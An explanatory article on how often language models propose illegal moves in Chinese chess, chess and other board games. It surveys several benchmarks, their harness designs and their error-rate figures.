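# Illegal moves by language models in board games, and the gap to human players

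## What makes a move legal, and how is a language model tested on it?

A move in a board game is illegal if the rules forbid it in the current position. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can recite the rules of chess or Chinese chess, but when researchers have shown them a position and asked for a move, they have often given an illegal one. These mistakes are convenient to study because the same few rules apply in every position, and a short program can determine with certainty whether a move is legal.

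A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When asked for a move, it writes text that contains one. An engine is a program built to play one game, such as Stockfish for chess or Pikafish for Chinese chess. It keeps an exact copy of the board, generates the moves that the rules allow and chooses among them. A language model on its own has no such generator, so it can write any text, including a move for a piece that was captured ten turns ago.

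A direct-answer model, such as DeepSeek-V3, gives its move without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write out extended reasoning before they answer. The distinction has since become less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has an adjustable reasoning effort. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested it at minimal and moderate settings, with quite different results.

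### The rules of Chinese chess

Chinese chess, or xiangqi, resembles chess but restricts its pieces more tightly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Xiangqi-R1* because this makes it a harder test of whether a model understands the board. Red and Black each have 16 pieces, which stand on the points where nine files (vertical lines) cross ten ranks (horizontal lines). A river separates the two halves of the board, and at each end is a palace, a three-by-three square of points that contains the King.

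| Piece | Movement | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| King (K) | One point along a line | Stays in the palace; may not face the other King on a file with nothing between them |
| Guard (A) | One point diagonally | Stays in the palace |
| Elephant (B) | Two points diagonally | Cannot cross the river; a piece on the midpoint blocks it |
| Knight (N) | One point along a line, then one diagonally outward | A piece on the first of those points blocks it |
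| Rook (R) | Any distance along a line | Cannot pass over a piece |
| Cannon (C) | Like the Rook when not capturing | Captures only by jumping over exactly one piece, of either colour |
| Pawn (P) | One point forward; after crossing the river, sideways as well | Never moves backward |

A King is in check when the enemy could capture it next move, and its owner must end the check at once. The Hong Kong Chinese Chess Association's *Chinese Chess Rules* lists the ways to end a Cannon's check: capturing the Cannon, moving away the piece it would jump over (if that piece belongs to the player in check), putting a second piece in between, or moving the King. In Chinese chess, a player with no legal move loses even when not in check, whereas in Western chess that is a draw.

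English names for xiangqi pieces vary. *Xiangqi*, the guide to the game on the online playing site PyChess, uses "advisors", "horses" and "chariots" for the pieces that Chen and colleagues call Guards, Knights and Rooks.

### Turning a board into text

Most of these tests give the model a position as text. The plainest way is to draw the grid. Here is the starting position, with capitals for Red:

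```
9  r n b a k a b n r
8  . . . . . . . . .
7  . c . . . . . c .
6  p . p . p . p . p
5  . . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . . .
3  P . P . P . P . P
2  . C . . . . . C .
1  . . . . . . . . .
0  R N B A K A B N R
   a b c d e f g h i
```

Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, packs the same board into one line. It runs from the top rank to the bottom one, with a slash between ranks and a digit for each run of empty points:

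`rnbakabnr/9/1c5c1/p1p1p1p1p/9/9/P1P1P1P1P/1C5C1/9/RNBAKABNR w`

The final "w" means that Red, the counterpart of White, is to move. Full FEN strings have a few more fields. The piece letters are not fully standard. The World Xiangqi Federation's description, *FEN for Xiangqi (Chinese Chess)*, uses H for the Knight and E for the Elephant, so it is safer to define the letters in the prompt.

The third option is a list of the moves so far, such as h2e2 h9g7 h0g2 i9h9. Each move is written as a start point followed by an end point, a format called ICCS after the initials of the early internet Chinese chess server it comes from. The reader has to work out the current position from the list, which is called state tracking. This is easy after four moves but not after sixty. A model that answers wrongly may have misapplied a rule, or it may have applied the rule correctly to an outdated position.

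Start-and-end notation also makes grading simple. Standard chess notation usually gives only the piece and its destination (Nf3), so the grader needs the board position to identify which knight moves.

### Legality and quality

The board state $s$ is everything that determines which moves the rules currently allow. The legality of a proposed move $m$ is a function $L(s, m)$, which is 1 if the rules allow $m$ in $s$ and 0 if they forbid it. Under the Laws of Chess approved by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a move is likewise legal if it meets every relevant requirement and illegal otherwise.

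The board state includes more than the positions of the pieces. In chess, a king that has moved and returned to its starting square can no longer castle, even though the board looks the same as if it had never moved. FEN for chess therefore has a field for castling rights, and another for en passant, a pawn capture that is available for only one turn. Chinese chess has neither rule, so the pieces and the side to move determine the legality of nearly every move. The exception is repetition. A player who keeps giving check must eventually play something else or lose, and a single position doesn't show how long the checking has gone on. A test built from isolated positions therefore doesn't cover this rule.

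A move's legality doesn't depend on its quality. Quality is usually measured by centipawn loss, which is how far an engine's evaluation of the position drops after the move, in hundredths of a pawn. Pleiss and colleagues give an example from a chess position with randomly placed pieces, where White's king was in check. At minimal effort, GPT-5 proposed a knight capture that was illegal because it left the king in check. At moderate effort, it found a different knight capture that dealt with the check and was legal, but lost 992 centipawns, more than the value of a queen.

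A player that picks at random among the legal moves has perfect legality and no skill at all. Averages can hide this, because Pleiss and colleagues charge an illegal move the maximum loss of 1,000 centipawns. Partly for that reason their random player scored better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on every type of position, and better than GPT-5 at minimal effort everywhere except in well-known openings. (They collected those models' answers in September and October 2025.)

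### Checking a move, step by step

A program that tests a proposed move can go through five steps:

1. **Find the piece.** The start point must hold a piece that belongs to the side to move.
2. **Apply its movement pattern.** The end point must lie at a distance and in a direction that this kind of piece can travel, inside any palace or river limit.
3. **Look for blocking pieces.** For a Rook that means every point on the way, for a Knight or an Elephant a single one. A capturing Cannon needs exactly one piece in its path.
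4. **Check the destination.** It must be empty or hold an enemy piece.
5. **Check the King's safety.** Make the move on a copy of the board, then see whether any enemy piece could capture the King, or whether the two Kings now face each other.

Chess programmers call a move that passes every step but the last "pseudo-legal", according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pseudo-Legal Move*. The distinction is useful because steps one to four require checking only the moving piece and a few squares around or ahead of it, while step five requires checking the board as it would be after the move, where any enemy piece might matter, however far away.

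In the starting position, Red has a Knight on b0, so the move b0d1 passes the first step. It also fits the Knight's pattern, since d1 is two files across and one rank up. But the Knight has to pass through c0 first, where Red's own Elephant stands, so the move is illegal even though d1 is empty. The move b0c2 is legal because it passes through b1, which is empty, lands on an empty point, and does not expose the King to attack. A knight in Western chess jumps over pieces in its way, so anyone who applies that rule here will mistake b0d1 for a legal move.

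The other example fails only at step five. Put the Red King on e0, the Black King on e9 and a Red Cannon on e4, with the rest of the board empty and Red to move:

`4k4/9/9/9/9/4C4/9/9/9/4K4 w`

Consider e4a4. The Cannon is Red's, it travels along lines, the way to a4 is clear and a4 is empty. Once it has gone, though, the Kings stare at each other down an open file. Club Xiangqi's *CXQ Chinese Chess Rules* call any such move illegal outright; PyChess's advice is to imagine that the Kings attack each other as Rooks do, which turns the ban into ordinary King safety. The Cannon has 15 moves here that pass the first four steps. The seven along the file are legal and the eight sideways ones are not. (A Rook would not work in this example. Alone between the Kings it would already be giving check, and then it could not be Red's turn.)

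### What the model sees, and what counts as an error

Chen and colleagues took 2,800 positions from expert games, a hundred for each number of pieces from 5 to 32, and listed every legal move in each beforehand so that they could grade an answer by looking it up. Their prompt, written in Chinese, summarizes the rules, explains the notation, and gives the position both as FEN and as a text board. The model must assess the position and name its best move. The summary omits that a Rook cannot pass over other pieces and that a player in check must get out of it, so the model has to know both rules already.

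Pleiss and colleagues give the model a FEN string but none of the rules of chess. They instruct it to return its move in a fixed format with at most three sentences of justification, forbid outside tools and warn that an illegal move counts as a failure.

The basic measure in either case is the illegal-move rate, the share of proposed moves that the rules forbid in the given board state. Pleiss and colleagues also count unreadable answers as illegal, which can raise the rate considerably. In March 2026, on boards with randomly placed pieces, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off had an illegal-move rate of 72.0%. But 200 of its 500 answers had been cut off at a limit of 1,024 tokens because the model had started to reason in prose, against instructions. Without those answers the rate was 54.3%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one also reflects failures to follow the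 required format, and the lower one leaves out positions that may have been harder than average.

Chen and colleagues report legal@k, the share of positions in which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is a legal move. With $k = 1$, this is one minus the illegal-move rate. A larger $k$ makes the test easier, but the score is then a poor measure of actual play unless something outside the model picks out the legal answer.

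When a model plays a whole game, the test harness (the program that shows it the board and checks its moves) may end the game after an illegal move or let the model try again. The forfeit rate, the share of games a model loses through illegal moves, therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. Under FIDE's fairly lenient rule for human players, the first completed illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the second normally loses the game.

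### From single moves to whole games

Small error rates per move add up quickly over a game. If a model plays a legal move with probability $p$ each time, and errors are independent, it makes 40 moves without an error with probability $p^{40}$. A harness that allows one retry per game raises this to $p^{40}(1 + 40(1-p))$.

| Legal moves | Games of 40 moves with no illegal move | Games with at most one |
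|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 92% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 67% | 94% |
| 95% | 13% | 39% |

A model that makes a legal move 99 times in 100 would forfeit a third of its games under a strict harness and about one in sixteen under a rule like FIDE's.

Real errors are not independent, however, partly because some positions are much harder than others. On Pleiss and colleagues' random boards, the models' illegal-move rates ranged from 21.9% to 99.3% when the side to move was in check, and from 0.9% to 87.8% when it was not. Checks tend to come in runs, as one player chases the other's king, so the errors will too. If a model tracks the board from a move list, misplacing one piece can also make several of its later moves illegal.

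Repeated attempts at the same position are not independent either, as Chen and colleagues' results show. DeepSeek-V3 gave a legal move 30% of the time on a single attempt. If every position were equally hard and each attempt independent, three attempts should produce at least one legal move in 66% of positions, but they did so in only 45%. Every other general-purpose model in the test also fell short of the rate calculated this way, except the weakest, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Allowing retries will therefore save fewer games than the table suggests, at least if the harness gives the model no hint about what went wrong.

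The share of clean games can be higher or lower depending on how illegal moves are spread across games. Suppose a model plays nine games in ten perfectly but loses track of the board in the tenth, where half its moves are illegal. Its moves are 95% legal overall, as in the bottom row of the table, but 90% of its games are clean instead of 13%. Now suppose the model makes exactly one illegal move in every game of 40 moves. Then 97.5% of its moves are legal, but none of its games are clean. Measuring a forfeit rate therefore requires playing full games, because the per-move rate alone does not determine it.

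## How often do general models play legal moves in Chinese chess?

In 2025, general models played legal moves in about one attempt in a hundred to about three in four, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues gave seven general-purpose models the same 2,800 positions from expert games and checked each answer against the list of legal moves. They favoured models with strong Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, and DeepSeek's models. "7B" in a model's name means it has seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each have 671 billion.

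| Model | Type | Legal | Good | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Direct-answer | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Doubao-Lite | Direct-answer | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct-answer | 30.2% | 8.6% | 1.8% |
| Doubao-Pro-1.5 | Direct-answer | 35.2% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 59.8% | 18.3% | 6.6% |
| Doubao-Pro-1.5-Think | Reasoning | 77.2% | 22.8% | 8.3% |

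These scores are for a single attempt. The "best" move is the first choice of the engine Pikafish, searching 25 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side). A move is "good" if Pikafish rates it within 100 centipawns of that choice. With 2,800 positions, the sampling error is at most about two percentage points either way.

The two 7B models, at the bottom of the range, did little better than random guessing. In the starting position, 44 of the 8,010 possible pairs of start and end points are legal moves, so a randomly chosen pair would be legal about 0.5% of the time.

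For all four of the stronger models, with or without reasoning, between 29% and 31% of legal moves were good. DeepSeek-R1 made twice as many good moves as DeepSeek-V3 mainly because it made twice as many legal ones, though its legal moves also matched Pikafish's first choice more often (11% against 6%). The comparison is a little unfair to R1, whose legal moves include many from positions where V3 failed to make a legal move, and those positions may be harder to play well. Chen and colleagues also give no score for a player that picks legal moves at random, so it is unclear how much skill a 30% share represents, especially since many moves in a quiet position are within 100 centipawns of the best.

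The models also had to judge whether Red was ahead, Black was ahead or the position was balanced. When DeepSeek-R1's move was legal, its judgment was right 34% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. DeepSeek-V3 was right 41% of the time.

### Is it harder than chess?

Chen and colleagues say they prefer Chinese chess to chess because chess has a regular geometry, so a model might learn each piece's typical displacements from game records and produce legal moves without much grasp of the board. In Chinese chess, the palace and the river make this approach more likely to produce illegal moves. For example, an Elephant can move from c0 to e2, but the same step from c4 to e6 is illegal because it crosses the river. Similarly, a Guard can move from e1 to f2 but not from f2 to g3, which is outside the palace.

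The argument is plausible, but the same restrictions also make some pieces' moves easier to memorise. A Guard can stand on only five points and an Elephant on seven, so Red's Guards have 8 conceivable moves and its Elephants 16, although an Elephant's path may still be blocked. The palace and the river don't restrict Rooks, Cannons or Knights. The 7B model that Chen and colleagues trained did make the most errors with the King, relative to how often it moved each piece, but they attribute this to checks and the rule against facing Kings rather than to the edge of the palace.

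The Chinese chess study did not test any model on chess, but *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) did, using 1,000 positions from games played on its own platform. Without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1 gave a legal move 82.5% of the time in chess, compared with 59.8% in Chinese chess. DeepSeek-V3 did so 66.2% of the time in chess, compared with 30.2% in Chinese chess. V3 was instructed to answer without reasoning when it scored 66.2%.

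Both models did much better at chess, but the difference in rules is only one possible reason. Liu and colleagues let reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens and included the last ten moves in the prompt. The models' training data also probably contained far more about chess than about Chinese chess, and an unfamiliar game would be harder even if its rules were no more complicated.

### With and without reasoning

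DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Chinese chess results, because they have the same base model and size. R1, the reasoning model, gave a legal move 59.8% of the time, compared with 30.2% for V3. ByteDance's pair of models shows a similar increase, from 35.2% to 77.2%.

The DeepSeek comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the two models' later training differed in other ways too. It's unclear which versions were tested, since Chen and colleagues say only that they used the latest ones, and DeepSeek had recently updated both models. Still, a difference of 30 points is far too large for sampling error, and written reasoning is the obvious explanation. A model that must name a move at once can't first list the pieces on a file or check whether a Knight is blocked.

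The gain disappeared at 7B. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a small Qwen model to imitate R1's written reasoning. It gave 36 legal moves in 2,800 positions, compared with 34 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Perhaps reasoning can't help a model that misreads the board, since each step then builds on a wrong position. But this pair is less well matched than the larger one, because the distilled model started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. The length of the answers is another, simpler possible explanation.

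### Truncated and unreadable answers

Chen and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they give a move, so an answer cut off at the limit may contain no move.

It is not clear which models had this limit. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on four A6000 graphics cards, which have 192 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have 671 billion parameters each and don't fit in that memory, so they must have run elsewhere, presumably on an online service with its own settings. The 7B models fit easily, so the limit probably did apply to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its 1.3% may largely reflect how seldom it finished. The comparison between the small models is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training doesn't help models of that size.

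If the limit also applied to DeepSeek-R1, the effect could be large. For example, if a fifth of its answers ended before reaching a move, its 59.8% would correspond to about 75% of the answers it completed. Chen and colleagues don't report how many answers the limit cut off.

They also don't say how they scored a move that their program couldn't read. The prompt asked for coordinates such as h2e2, but Chinese players usually write a move as four characters that name the piece, its file and where it goes. A model that has learned from Chinese game records could easily use that notation and name a legal move that a program looking for coordinates would miss. A low score can reflect a failure to deliver an answer as well as ignorance of the rules, as with Claude Opus 4.6 on random chess boards, where two in five answers hit a token limit. If such failures counted as illegal moves, the models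 knew the rules better than the table suggests.

The choice of positions also affects the scores, so the error rate over a real game could be higher or lower. Chen and colleagues kept only positions in which the side to move went on to win or draw, because they wanted good moves to learn from. That probably leaves out many positions where a player is fending off repeated checks, and in chess illegal moves were more frequent in check. They also took equal numbers of positions for every piece count, so boards with five pieces count as much as boards with 32, even though many games end long before only five pieces are left.

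Chen and colleagues contrast their results with the play of people who know the rules. They write that nearly 100% of most such people's moves are valid, but they did not test any people.

### Three attempts at the same position

The shortfall that DeepSeek-V3 showed over three attempts appears in all four of the stronger models that Chen and colleagues tested. The table compares their scores with $1-(1-p)^3$, the share of positions where at least one of three independent attempts would succeed if each had probability $p$ of success. The last column gives the share of positions failed on the first attempt where one of the next two succeeded, calculated as the rise in score from one attempt to three divided by the share of positions failed at first.

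| Model | One attempt | Three, if independent | Three, observed | Failures made good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.2% | 66.0% | 45.0% | 21% |
| Doubao-Pro-1.5 | 35.2% | 72.8% | 53.5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.8% | 93.5% | 89.4% | 74% |
| Doubao-Pro-1.5-Think | 77.2% | 98.8% | 93.5% | 72% |

When DeepSeek-V3 failed on a position, it usually failed again. Two more attempts corrected 21% of its failures, compared with the 51% expected if attempts were independent. Many of its errors therefore come from something about the position that misleads the model each time. DeepSeek-R1 repeated its errors much less often. Two more attempts corrected 74% of its failures, not far below the 84% expected if attempts were independent.

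A crude approximation is that a language model never finds a legal move in some positions and succeeds with the same probability $r$ on each attempt in the rest, which make up a share $q$ of the total. One attempt then succeeds in a share $qr$ of all positions, and at least one of three attempts succeeds in a share $q(1-(1-r)^3)$. Solving for DeepSeek-V3 gives $q = 47\%$ and $r = 64\%$. For DeepSeek-R1, $q$ is 94% and $r$ is again 64%. Under these assumptions, reasoning let DeepSeek find a legal move at least some of the time in almost every position, but did not make it more reliable in the positions it could handle. For the Doubao pair, $q$ rises from 57% to 94% and $r$ from 62% to 82%, so reasoning helped with both.

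Two equations in two unknowns can nearly always be made to fit, and real positions surely range from easy to hard instead of falling into two groups. The pattern could also have other causes. A model's repeated answers vary more when its settings allow more randomness, and Chen and colleagues used the default settings, which may differ between models. Also, if R1's reasoning exceeded a token limit on one attempt but not on the next, its failures would look like momentary slips.

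Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scores 1.2% with one attempt and 4.7% with three, which is odd because three attempts that each succeed 1.2% of the time can cover at most 3.6% of the positions. Either the first attempt was unlucky, which is quite possible with only 34 successes, or the two scores come from separate runs.

### Newer models

A later test included DeepSeek-R1 alongside much newer models. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had twelve models play Red against Pikafish in 119 endgames where Red can force checkmate. Each model played every endgame three times in each of two settings. In one, the test harness showed the board and listed the legal moves at every turn, so the model only had to choose from the list. In the other, meant as blindfold play, the harness showed the board once and afterwards reported only the moves. A model lost the game if it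 repeatedly tried illegal moves in one turn, or if it repeatedly failed to issue any command.

| Model | Lost this way, blindfold | Lost this way, moves listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.2% | 2.2% |
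| Seed 2.0 Pro | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31.9% | 0.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.8% | 1.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.8% | 0.8% |

The instructions for the blindfold games were wrong, which helps explain some models' very poor results in the blindfold column. They described the standard opening position and said that the model would never see the board, but the first message then showed it an endgame. Of the 3,304 moves that the harness rejected on the first turn, 2,330 would have been legal only from the opening position, so the models that chose them were applying the rules to the board that the instructions described. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each lost more than 300 of their 357 blindfold games in this way or a similar one before making a single move. Because of a software fault, every model was also told throughout both settings that no King was in check, which may have led to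 more illegal moves.

All twelve models received the same faulty instructions, so their results can still be compared. DeepSeek R1 lost a quarter of its blindfold games through illegal moves or missing commands, while the three best models lost about one in a hundred or fewer that way. But part of that gap must come from whether a model noticed that the instructions and the board disagreed.

Qwen 3.7 Max is another case where a formatting problem can be mistaken for a legality problem. It lost 91 games in the setting with listed moves. Across all twelve models, only 12 games in that setting ended because of too many illegal moves, so Qwen lost at least 79 of its 91 games because it issued no command.

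Even when given a list of the legal moves, the models often broke the rules when they looked ahead. They could try out a line on a copy of the board by writing the moves for both sides, but the list covered only the first move. Single moves were legal 96.3% of the time. Only 47.6% of lines of three or four plies were legal throughout, and 37.4% of lines of five to eight plies. Length alone doesn't account for the whole drop, because different models preferred different lengths (GPT-5.5 mostly tried one move at a time).

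Chai and colleagues then repeated part of the test with corrected instructions and a working check signal, using only the two strongest models. With the board shown once and no list of legal moves, the harness rejected 6.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempted moves and 3.6% of GPT-5.5's. These are the best available figures for newer models in Chinese chess and are far below DeepSeek-R1's 40% in the 2025 test, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Chai and colleagues used only 20 positions for Gemini and 21 for GPT-5.5, all of which the model had already won at least once, which should make the rates lower than they would be on new positions. But their models also had to keep track of the board after the first move, which Chen and colleagues' test did not require.

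The endgames were also short, with checkmate at most six Red moves away. If errors were independent and their rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would play 40 moves without an illegal one in 23% of games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6%.

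## Do illegal moves turn up in other board games?

Researchers have recorded illegal moves by language models in chess, Connect Four, Ludo and even tic-tac-toe, where a player only has to pick an empty square. Games with more complicated rules did not always produce more illegal moves. The rates depended heavily on the test harness, especially on whether it listed the legal moves.

### Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess

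In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play one another at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess. Tic-tac-toe players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and Connect Four players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold six discs each. Each pair of models played ten games of tic-tac-toe, ten of Connect Four and four of chess. The harness listed all the legal moves at every turn, so a model only had to pick one. A model that gave ten illegal moves in a row in one turn lost the game.

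The table shows illegal moves per 100 turns in each game, then the share of chess games the model lost through illegal moves.

| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Chess | Chess games lost this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.3 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.3% |
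| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.6 | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.9 | 1.8 | 26.5 | 6.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1 | 3.9 | 37.1 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.1 | 7.8 | 50.3 | 90.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 20.0 | 63.2 | 96.2% |

Models lost games because of illegal moves almost only in chess. No model lost at tic-tac-toe this way, and only Mistral 7B did at Connect Four, in 0.8% of its games. But half of the models made more illegal moves per turn in tic-tac-toe than in chess, so Yao and colleagues' conclusion that more complex games lead to more illegal moves is true of lost games but not of individual moves.

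All 14 models also made more illegal moves in tic-tac-toe than in Connect Four, which is a much bigger game. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because a tic-tac-toe move needs two coordinates and a Connect Four move only one. A simpler explanation is that fewer of the possible moves in Connect Four are illegal. A column stays open until it holds six discs, so early in the game any column is legal, whereas every turn of tic-tac-toe fills a square. Over a full game of tic-tac-toe, a player that chose among the nine squares at random would pick an occupied one on its first attempt in 44% of turns. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 70B came close to that rate, although their prompts listed the empty squares.

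Neither explanation accounts for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which made 22.3 illegal moves per 100 turns in tic-tac-toe but 1.7 in chess, even though almost every conceivable chess move is illegal. Notation may matter, because chess moves, unlike tic-tac-toe moves, have a standard written form that is common in training data.

A model's rate of illegal moves per turn also doesn't reliably predict how many games it loses through them. Qwen2.5 72B made more illegal chess moves per turn than GPT-4o mini but lost far fewer games that way, so it must have recovered more often when it tried again. Claude 3.5 Haiku's illegal moves seem to have come in bursts. If its games lasted 31 turns on average, the ten illegal moves that ended each lost game would account for its whole rate.

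### Single rules in Ludo

Ludo is a dice race for two to four players with four pieces each. A player rolls the die and chooses which piece to advance. A piece needs a six to leave its base and an exact roll to finish. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on 480 handmade positions, each presenting one kind of choice. The prompt gives the rules, the roll and each piece's position as a number, but doesn't list the legal moves. The model names the piece it wants to move and gets no second attempt.

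| Model | Illegal answers, all kinds of position | Illegal answers when a roll would overshoot the finish |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 39% | 55% |

The averages cover 11 kinds of position with 40 examples each, so Qwen-Plus's 4% is 18 illegal answers. Of these, 17 were in the overshoot positions, and it followed the other rules almost perfectly. This weakness could be hard to see in full games. If one turn in a hundred offered a chance to overshoot, Qwen-Plus's overall illegal-move rate would be about 0.7%.

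Qwen-Plus could have answered legally in the other 57% of cases without applying the rule, just by choosing a different piece. The 43% of answers that were illegal could also have come from miscounting the distance to the finish while applying the rule.

Qwen-2.5-7B made no illegal choices in the three kinds of position where the player has rolled a six, but between 28% and 68% of its answers were illegal in the other kinds. Jain and Kumar suggest that the choices after a six are simpler. However, a six also lets pieces leave the base, so more answers are legal. A model that ignored the rule about leaving the base would make no illegal choices after a six but many after other rolls, so a perfect score after a six doesn't show that a model follows that rule.

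### Full games in ChessArena

Liu and colleagues, whose chess scores for DeepSeek's models were well above the Chinese chess ones, also had models play full games. Their platform, ChessArena, hosted over 800 games among 13 models, most of them from 2025. It has four modes of play:

- **Bullet:** the model sees the board and must answer without any reasoning.
- **Blitz:** a direct-answer model sees the board and may reason before it moves.
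- **Standard:** a reasoning model sees the board and reasons before it moves.
- **Blindfold:** the model sees only the moves so far, as a conversation, and has to work out the board state.

Liu and colleagues gave most models a list of legal moves because those models could not play effectively without one. A model could also retry five times in a turn before it forfeited the game. Even so, in a breakdown of 1,218 games, 31.1% ended in a forfeit because a model failed to produce a legal move, while 25.2% ended in checkmate. These forfeits were the main reason some models were rated below a player that chose legal moves at random.

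Seven models played Maia-1100, a program trained to imitate amateur players, four or eight times each, and none won any of the 44 games. Liu and colleagues put Maia's level at about 1600 on a popular chess site, roughly that of an average player there. Illegal moves were only part of the problem. On 1,000 test positions, o3 gave a legal move 98.0% of the time without a list of legal moves, but it chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 62.0% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Maia.

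Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, Qwen3-8B, on chess. They first trained it on chess discussions and good moves by stronger models, then rewarded it for readable answers, legal moves and strong moves. Without a list of legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal on the test positions rose from 9.8% to 87.6%, above DeepSeek-R1's 82.5%. In full games without a list, only 69.3% of its attempts were legal.

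### Kaggle's Game Arena

Kaggle, which is owned by Google, launched its Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament on 5–7 August 2025. Chess.com's preview, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), lists eight entrants from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Each match was a best-of-four series, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

All four first-day matches ended 4–0, as PedroPinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 4 and o3 eliminated Claude 4 Opus, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi k2. In the final, o3 beat Grok 4, according to Chess.com's *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final, Wins Kaggle's AI Chess Exhibition*. These scores alone don't distinguish wins by checkmate from wins by forfeit.

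The tournament was partly a show. Google said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that the real ranking would come from an all-play-all contest with over a hundred games per pair. The ranking that followed used 40 or more, according to the organisers' statement in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the platform's rules and reports a larger contest among models available in February 2026. At every turn, the harness gives the model the position as FEN and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal or badly formatted answer, it sends only a notice that the move was not legal and a request for another. The model has three retries, and a fourth failure in the same turn loses the game.

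| Model | Failed attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (previews) | under 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | typically well under 1 |
| o3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | over 5, often over 10 |

In a game of 40 moves, 0.2 failures per game means that about one attempt in 200 fails, and ten failures per game means that one in five does. A model's failure count also varied with the strength of its opponent.

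In games with many failures, only about 10–20% of the failures came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute this partly to memorised openings. They often saw a model in check propose a move that left its king in check. The pattern was similar when they started games from 20 different popular openings.

### Reading pictures of real games

*LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark called LudoBench, which is unrelated to the game of Ludo. It consists of 638 questions about pictures of five tabletop games: Kingdomino, Carcassonne, Catan, Res Arcana and Pax Renaissance. The games' rulebooks run from 4 to 44 pages.

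The questions have three levels of difficulty. In Kingdomino, where players build a kingdom out of tiles, a simple question is how many crowns the picture shows. A harder one is how many points the kingdom scores, which requires applying the rule that each territory earns its number of squares times its number of crowns. The hardest questions are about the best play, such as which new tile would add the most points.

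| Tier | Nine models, average | Hobbyist players |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what is on the table | 63% | 96.7% |
| Applying the rules | 36% | 89.1% |
| Finding the best play | 8% | 82.2% |

The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The hobbyists were three students, who could consult the full rulebook. The models' averages combine runs with the rulebook as text, runs with it as images and runs without it, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. This could matter a good deal for the rules questions, but much less for the simple ones, which don't require the rules.

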